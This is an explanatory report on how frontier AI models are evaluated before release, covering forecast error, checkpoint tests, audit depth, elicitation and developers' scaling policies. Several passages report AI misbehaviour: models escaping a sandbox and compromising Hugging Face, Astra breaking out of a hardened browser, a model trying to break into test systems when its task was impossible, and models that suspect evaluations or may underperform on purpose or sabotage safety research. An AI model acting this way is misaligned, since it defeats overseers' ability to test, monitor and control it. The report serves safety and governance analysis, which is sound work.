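The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. The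 improvement over Sol is still striking, and the institute describes a rapid advance since April.

Other tests of the same two generations show much less uniform gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, these rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task at the top level. Sol did about equally well at the three lower levels, so its scores did not indicate where the next model would gain most. Its score of zero on Zero Energy was even less informative, since Sol could have been one step or twenty steps short of succeeding.

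### Planning for the upper end of the forecast

A single-number forecast doesn't show these errors. Suppose a new model needs a full audit if it has at least 4 times the effective compute of its reference model, and the developer's central forecast is 3 times. The forecast is below the trigger, but the actual gain could still reach it, so light screening may not be enough.

Now suppose that past forecasts were off by a typical ratio. Logarithms are a natural way to measure the spread of these errors, because they treat a gain twice as large as expected and one half as large as errors of the same size. If the errors in the natural logarithm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, then about two-thirds of the time the true gain would be between 1.8 and 4.9 times.

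The chance of exceeding 4 times follows in two steps:

1. The trigger is ln(4) − ln(3) = 0.288 above the forecast, or 0.288 / 0.5 = 0.58 standard deviations.
2. A bell curve has about 28% of its area beyond that point.

The 95th percentile, which the gain has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is 3 × e^(1.645 × 0.5), or about 6.8 times. The result is quite sensitive to the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation (natural log) | Chance of exceeding 4 times | 95th percentile |
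|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 12% | 4.5 times |
| 0.5 | 28% | 6.8 times |
| 0.8 | 36% | 11.2 times |

A developer that based the depth of its audit on the middle of the forecast would under-audit more than a quarter of such models, so it should use the upper end instead. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly giving a model the light check, and the standard deviation is 0.5, it should use that check only for models with a forecast gain below 4 / 2.28, or about 1.8 times.

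Even this assumes that forecasts are right on average. If the true median is 4 times when the developer forecasts 3, the chance of exceeding the trigger is 50% and the 95th percentile is 9.1 times. Given the record of recent years, it is quite plausible that forecasts are too low. A developer can estimate the bias and the spread by comparing past forecasts with what happened, though a handful of runs will give only a rough estimate.

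### Testing at checkpoints

Developers can replace part of the forecast with evidence by testing the model during the run. They save checkpoints and can run a small set of tests, or leading indicators, on each. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring loss on scientific and technical texts, along with scores on benchmarks that the new model is unlikely to saturate. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show these figures in real time. If an indicator jumps and closer testing confirms a danger, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the run.

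Tests on an early checkpoint can overstate or understate the final model's abilities. The checkpoint may do badly on a benchmark because nobody has yet fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and the Forum considers it difficult to predict final abilities from early snapshots. Briefly fine-tuning the checkpoint before the test would give a fairer result but take more time and compute.

Hillebrandt proposed shortening the intervals between tests as a run approaches the ability of the last frontier model. Under the proposal, a developer with a new algorithm or dataset should first train with far less compute than that model used, then pause and test the result. If the small model already matches the old frontier, that is a sign that the full run will go far past it. Training would also stop automatically at any sharp break in the curve. The proposal limited any run to 10^26 FLOP, which Model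 M's 3×10^26 exceeds, but the reasoning about intervals doesn't depend on that figure.

The right interval between tests depends on how much warning they can give. Testers usually look for precursors, which are milder abilities expected to appear before a dangerous one. Suppose a precursor appears at 1×10^26 FLOP and the dangerous ability at 1.5×10^26. A developer that tests at every doubling of compute might test at 0.9×10^26 and find nothing, then test at 1.8×10^26 and find both. Testing at every 25% increase would catch the precursor at about 1.1×10^26, in time to stop training before the dangerous ability appears.

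More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a jump that isn't there, and the errors are independent, five tests give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm and fifteen give 54%. Automatically stopping an expensive run at every alarm would be hard to sustain. A better rule is to repeat the test immediately, with more questions and better elicitation, and to pause the run if the jump remains or if the testers cannot explain it.

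### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused a training run in the summer of 2026 after two separate events. In July, it disclosed that its models had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored the work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

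The second event concerned Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

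Without waiting for a firm answer, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new requirements. This may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

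On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI was training and testing models at smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covered. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

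OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 more recent flaws in case the model had seen the old ones in training. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release but planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

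OpenAI dates the two-week pause to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so an accident prompted it rather than a capability forecast. The Astra finding of 7 August led to the stricter controls on Astra, not to the pause. OpenAI held the large run for future versions of Astra until its training environment met higher standards of safety and security.

OpenAI was right to act on an uncertain measurement when it could not rule out the worst case, and later tests supported the decision. But the evidence came from a model that already had the ability. Until that summer, OpenAI had not monitored every training run that used tools. It also did not publish the results of the smaller runs or a measurable condition for restarting the large one, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether holding it for ten more days would have been better. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails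 prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

### Stating the assumptions behind a forecast

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that any regulation that relies on evaluations should make developers list the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Outside experts would then review the justifications. For a forecast, the developer would have to show that:

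- it has considered every relevant way the next model could cause harm;
- its tests are a good measure of the precursor abilities, and draw them out fully;
- the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors;
- the gap in compute between the two is wide enough for the tests to catch the first before the second arrives;
- it is tracking everything that could raise capability, including data and algorithms as well as compute;
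- its forecasts are accurate enough to rely on.

Some of these assumptions can be defended. For example, a developer knows what it is putting into a run and can report it honestly. The assumption about the compute gap is much harder to defend, because nobody has a method for predicting how wide the gap will be, or whether there will be one. A precursor and the dangerous ability may have a common cause and appear together. Barnett and Thiergart also pointed out in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts. Benchmark forecasts now have some track record, and it is a reason not to assume they are accurate.

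They conclude that development should stop if the tests show an unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. They also say that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so the rule could halt much of frontier development immediately. Governments that want development to continue will not adopt the rule in that form, and developers would have a strong incentive to write confident justifications for weak assumptions.

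The requirement to disclose is useful even without the halt. A regulator could require deeper audits wherever an assumption is weak, starting with forecast accuracy, the easiest to check. Each developer would record its forecast before a run and the measured gain afterwards. The regulator could then calculate the standard deviation from these records instead of accepting a figure the developer picked.

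## What a light audit and a deep audit consist of

A light audit may take a few days and a deep one several months. They also differ in the kind of test, how hard testers push the model, how many attempts they make, and how much access, information and time the developer gives them.

### From comparison to simulation

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of capability assessment. The lightest, a relative capability assessment, compares a new model with one that testers have already examined. Testers run the same benchmarks on both, such as LAB-Bench for practical biology research or SWE-bench for software engineering. They may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores look worrying. The work is mostly automated and takes days.

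A comparison with an earlier model can support release if the new model is less capable than one the developer judged safe without safeguards. It can also support release if the new model is about as capable as one that needed particular safeguards, provided the developer applies similar ones. Any mistake in the earlier audit carries over to both arguments, and neither applies to a model that is clearly more capable than all previous models.

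A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply a skill or piece of knowledge that an attacker needs and usually lacks (the bottleneck). It doesn't need a safe model for comparison. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. They use benchmarks, controlled trials and red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. If novices with the model still do much worse than trained experts, the bottleneck probably remains. For a model near a threshold, this work takes a few days to a couple of weeks.

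The conclusion depends on having identified the right bottleneck. A model that is poor at devising new biological threats might still help with another part of the work. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

Threat simulation relies less on such assumptions because testers act out large parts of an attack from start to finish. In biology, they give novices harmless stand-in tasks and compare success rates between those who can use the model and those limited to ordinary online resources. In cybersecurity, the model may attack a simulated network by itself, as in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test. A simulation can also show how well proposed safeguards work. The Forum gives no standard duration. It suggests that developers might run simulations periodically instead of before every release,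 to estimate the risk from a whole generation of models.

Even a simulation can overstate or understate the risk. The organisers of a trial supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. A small trial can also easily miss a real effect. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, a trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 15 in each group would usually miss it.

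Testers can use the three types in sequence, moving to a deeper one when a lighter one cannot rule out danger, but they often run them in parallel. A trial with novices, for instance, can show that the experts chose the wrong bottleneck.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Every model the framework covers goes through scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of abilities related to a capability threshold. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies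 and tests by outside evaluators.

Scalable evaluations need about as few resources as the Forum's relative comparisons, but they measure each version of a model against the same fixed score. This guards against small gains adding up unnoticed, but someone has to set the score correctly. Periodic deep dives partly check this, since they can show whether the automated tests still track the danger.

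A low score on a light test is also more conclusive than a high one. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. A low score can therefore end the audit, while a high one leads to gathering more evidence or taking precautions. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, including Astra, which it could not clear in August.

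### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Because a low score can end the audit, testers need to know that the model could not easily have done better. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may find better techniques after release.

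The right amount of elicitation depends on what a realistic attacker could do and on the expected capability gain. For a small update, the Frontier Model Forum thinks testers may be able to use earlier audits to estimate the effect of better elicitation. After a large jump, they need new experiments, because techniques that added little to the old model may add a lot to the new one.

Testers must then decide how many attempts to make. If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

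(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that fails all ten attempts in a light test could still have a true success rate of one in four. When there are about 30 or more attempts and all of them fail, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate.

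Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% success rate therefore offers little protection if a computer can easily repeat the attack, but it may be acceptable if every attempt takes months of laboratory work and materials that are hard to obtain.

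Showing that a model has an ability takes far fewer attempts than showing that it lacks one, because a single genuine success is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts at Zero Energy, which implies, at the same confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions. Most of the effort in a deep audit goes into trying to show that an ability is absent.

The calculation assumes that the test is sound. If a tool was broken, 300 failures would give the same 1% limit, but the auditor would learn nothing from them. Three hundred failures on one task are also weak evidence about other tasks. If testers attempt 300 different tasks once each, the 1% limit applies to the average success rate, and the model might still succeed reliably at one kind of task in a hundred.

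Comparisons between models need large samples too. If two equally capable models each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, their scores will differ by up to 14 points in 95% of comparisons through chance alone. With 1,000 questions, that range shrinks to about 4 points. An auditor therefore needs a long test to confirm that a gain is small.

### Access, information and time

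Outside evaluators can use only what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combines them into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box: send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusal training | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
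| Access Level 2 | Grey-box: also fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives each possible next token | Substantial, including the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| Access Level 3 | White-box: also inspect and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

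Deeper access can reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. By the calculation above, a black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts to rule out an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts. A grey-box tester can calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly from the token probabilities. This method is much less useful for a long task that can be completed in many ways.

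Other substitutions don't work. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and black-box tests may miss it even if the evaluators have the whole training dataset. A team with one week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could already provide Access Level 2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a model with unpublished weights.

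Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious problems with existing tests, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than the average gap between Google's autumn releases. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time and release a version noticeably different from the one the evaluators examined. It seems more sensible to give outside evaluators the full four weeks with a few important models and to compare minor updates with those.

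### Assurance and independence

Access describes what evaluators receive. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far anyone else can rely on the evaluators' conclusion. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
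| AAL-2 | Months at least | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas they did not sample, and undisclosed training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

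Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They do not otherwise say which models need which level.

Only AAL-1 is at all suited to auditing a single release. At each higher level, auditors examine more of the company, including its records, staff and computers. That work could still make light checks of later models more credible. For example, at AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations. If the results match, they have some reason to trust the developer's next automated comparison.

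An audit's independence is separate from its technical depth. Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams apart from the teams that build models, but Brundage and colleagues do not count an internal audit department as independent. At AAL-2, they call for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, they require the audit's funding to come from someone other than the audited company.

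A review by outsiders can still be light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR had the deeper access that Anthropic has since announced. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers could find weak reasoning in the report but could not determine whether the underlying evidence was sound.

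A developer can also skip independent testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had not sent Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing when the model came out in September 2026. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. A minor version number may well mean a small capability gain, but an outside test is most useful when the developer has underestimated the gain.

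### Distance to the threshold

A model's distance from a capability threshold can outweigh the size of its gain. Suppose that Model X is 20 points below a threshold on some scale, and that its next version should gain 10 points. Model Y is 2 points below and should gain 1. If past estimates had errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chances of crossing are:

- **Model X:** the new version should end up 10 points short, or 2.5 standard deviations, which gives a 0.6% chance of crossing.
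- **Model Y:** the new version should end up 1 point short, or 0.25 standard deviations, which gives a 40% chance of crossing.

Model Y's gain is a tenth as large, but its new version is about 65 times as likely to cross the threshold, so it should have the deeper audit.

The size of the gain still matters, partly because large gains are harder to predict. If the standard deviation for Model X were 8 points instead of 4, its chance of crossing would be 11%. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers also set a performance increase or time interval that triggers a comprehensive assessment, however far away the threshold seems, in case a gain brings unexpected abilities.

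The hard part is measuring how far a model is from a threshold, because a threshold usually describes something that could happen in the world, such as a novice making a known biological weapon with the model's help, while a test produces a score. To decide which score corresponds to the danger, testers can use the performance of human experts as a guide, or see how benchmark scores relate to success in a threat simulation, and then add a safety margin. A developer that has never run a deep audit in some field therefore has little basis for claiming that its models are far below the threshold there.

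### When a deeper audit is worth its cost

After a light audit, going deeper is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × d × r × H > C

Here *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, given the light result. *d* is the probability that the deeper audit would reveal this, and *r* is the share of the harm that the developer's response would then prevent. *H* is the expected harm from releasing such a model with ordinary safeguards, and *C* is the cost of the audit, including delay and false alarms.

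As an invented example, consider an incident that causes $1 billion in damage, the figure that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses (along with more than 50 deaths) to define a severe harm. If releasing a model over the threshold adds a 10% chance of such an incident, *H* is $100 million. If the deeper audit would catch half of these models and the response would prevent 80% of the harm, the benefit is *p* × $40 million. If the audit costs $1 million and the delay another $5 million, going deeper is worthwhile when *p* is above 15%.

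Model Y, at 40%, easily qualifies, because the expected benefit is $16 million and the cost is $6 million. Model X does not qualify at 0.6%, or even at 11%. But if *H* were $200 million, the break-even point would fall to 7.5%, and Model X would qualify under the less certain forecast of 11%. Nobody knows *H* to within a factor of two, so the formula is better for comparing models than for settling a close case.

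A developer pays all of *C* but would probably bear only part of *H*, so it will tend to favour lighter audits than the public would want, even if it estimates the probabilities honestly. This is a good reason not to leave the choice of depth entirely to developers.

Deeper testing is also worth nothing if the developer would make the same decision whatever the result. Some developers add stronger safeguards before they know whether a model needs them, then continue testing during a limited release. If those safeguards are cheap, adding them early may be better than paying for a long audit to show that they are unnecessary. Testers still have to check that the safeguards work.

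### Models that suspect a test

More attempts, better access and more time all help when a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but they may help much less if it suspects it is being tested. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. The testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research and examine whether the model can distinguish the simulation from real use.

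*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers therefore have few examples of how the model behaves without that suspicion. The results in those cases aren't necessarily wrong, because a model can consider this possibility and still behave normally.

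If testers run 300 trials and see no sabotage, that would normally limit the true rate to 1%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of them, that leaves only 12 where it doesn't. In the worst case, the other 288 provide no evidence about real use, and the 12 are compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 22%. Those 12 may also be atypical, since something about the scenarios may have made them more convincing.

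Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring the effect. Reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. However, cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and an auditor cannot correct the results without one.

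The percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts in Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in some of the most important scenarios, including those about resisting shutdown. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness, so a falling percentage would not necessarily be good news.

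Capability tests are less exposed to this problem because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks, though it can hide one. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who suspect deliberate underperformance should find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Cheating can still inflate a score. In one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

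The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is sensible, because testers cannot reliably observe some behaviour in advance. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, being able to change a deployment quickly mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. It protects much less against a sudden, severe attack, because the harm itself may be the first clear sign of danger.

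## Developers' rules for when a new model gets a full assessment

In 2023 and 2024, three developers each set a limit on how much a model's effective compute could rise before they would test it again. OpenAI chose a twofold rise, Anthropic fourfold and Google DeepMind sixfold. All three have since replaced the limit with a judgement about whether a model is significantly more capable.

### Anthropic's first rule

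Version 1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

A gap between tests is safe only if a model cannot become dangerous before the next one. Anthropic therefore planned a buffer, with tests triggering a warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoids the warning may have four times as much effective compute by the next test, and would then still need 1.5 times as much (6/4) to become dangerous. This remaining margin gives testers time to finish while training continues.

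Testers could have little time in a large run. If a 100-day run proceeds at a steady rate and ends at 12 times the effective compute of the last tested model, it reaches 4 times that compute on day 33 and 6 times on day 50, which leaves testers 17 days.

Neither Version 2.2 nor the changelogs explain why the interval is four. It had to be smaller than the buffer, but three or five would also have met that condition.

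When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to show the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models.

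A strict deadline had been pushing the testers towards worse evaluations. According to Anthropic, they used the three-day delay to improve their elicitation, and the evaluations were better as a result.

### A quick check, then a comprehensive assessment

Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The rule then stayed the same through Version 2.2, which was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. It worked in four steps:

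1. Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment, comparing the model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.
2. The model counted as "notably more capable" if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed a rise of at least 4 times in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains had accumulated.
3. If neither condition held, the model needed no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.
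4. If either condition held, Anthropic carried out the comprehensive assessment, ideally finishing within about a month.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. Staff first had to argue convincingly that they had identified the most important ways an attacker could use it. They then had to test for the necessary skills and check that any failures were not caused by the test. They also had to test versions without safety training, using the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might have. Finally, they informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.

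The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If it was not, Anthropic would treat the model as over the threshold, strengthen the safeguards, and check that the model did not also need the next level of protection.

This design was sensible for several reasons. Anthropic compared each version with the last fully assessed model, so a series of small gains could not add up to a large one without an assessment. The officer could add an assessment but not cancel one. The policy also took some account of how close a model was to a threshold. If a model was only just below one, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

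Version 2.0 also dropped two other fixed numbers, the sixfold buffer and a target of using 1% of compute for elicitation, after Anthropic found that specific methods could become outdated as research progressed. Anthropic replaced its list of prespecified tests with a broader requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, because its most accurate tests kept changing.

### What can happen inside the interval

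In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used for frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, and that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these raised effective compute about 12-fold a year, or fourfold in just under seven months. At that pace, the compute trigger and the six-month trigger would have come at about the same time.

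But the gains from pre-training and post-training multiply. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training added a further threefold gain per year, or about 1.7 times in six months. A model just short of both triggers could therefore have improved by nearly 4 × 1.7, or about 7 times, without needing a comprehensive assessment. Under Version 1, the three-month limit would have kept the total to about 5.3 times, within the sixfold buffer. The longer interval made better tests possible but allowed gains larger than that buffer.

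The 2018–2024 figures probably understate the current problem, because more of the improvement now comes from post-training. If post-training produced a 9-fold gain each year, six months of it would produce a 3-fold gain, and a model just short of both triggers would have gained about 12-fold in total. A calendar limit works well only while the pace of improvement stays roughly constant.

### From testing rules to Risk Reports

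In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the chapter on capability assessments with one on Risk Reports. These are public documents in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its models, describes its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and on 2 December 2026 it listed Version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

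Under Version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies grouping them.

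Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- **Public release:** Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- **Internal use:** Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

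Version 3.4 sets no number for "significantly", in effective compute or on any other scale, so the policy no longer contains a measurable gain at which the deeper assessment must begin. Versions 1 and 2 determined when Anthropic had to test a model, while Version 3.4 mostly determines when it has to publish an analysis. Anthropic still tests new models before release and describes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

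The timing rules allow some delay. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 31 January that covers models as of 1 January. If it releases a model on 2 January that it considers only slightly more capable, that model would not have to appear in a Risk Report until the end of July, nearly seven months after its release. For internal models, the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching one.

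The reports are far more extensive than a comparison of scores. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings alone rests on eight main claims. Part of that argument draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is weaker support after a large jump in capabilities. Anthropic's listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

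### OpenAI: from a doubling to a list of deployments

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, had the shortest compute interval of the three. OpenAI planned to evaluate its models as often as needed to catch any real change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The breakthrough condition helped catch advances that might show up late, or not at all, in an estimate of compute.

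The 2025 framework has no compute trigger. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. The examples include:

- new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release;
- agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, including important ones that only OpenAI's own staff use;
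- significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as opening fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if they make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- small updates, or smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

Models derived from an assessed model are sometimes exempt. Covered models go through the scalable evaluations, and through a deep dive if the Safety Advisory Group asks for one.

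The list handles changes in deployment much better than a compute interval could, because opening a model to fine-tuning requires no additional training compute. Its weakness is that OpenAI must test a small update to discover that it is "unexpectedly" capable, and the list does not specify how thorough that first test should be.

### Google DeepMind: from six times to a material increase

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Like Anthropic, it planned tests that would give a warning some way before a model became dangerous.

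If the three companies measured effective compute the same way, and it grew 12-fold a year as it did from 2018 to 2024, their intervals would compare as follows.

| Framework | Compute trigger | Time needed to reach it | Separate time limit |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | About 3 months | None fixed |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | About 7 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | 4 times | About 7 months | 6 months |
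| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | About 9 months | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

Testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute is not necessarily less safe than testing after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's longer interval would be safer than OpenAI's if its tests gave a warning 10 times short of the dangerous level of compute and OpenAI's only 1.5 times short. The size of this buffer matters as much as the frequency of the tests, and Anthropic's experience suggests that nobody could measure it well.

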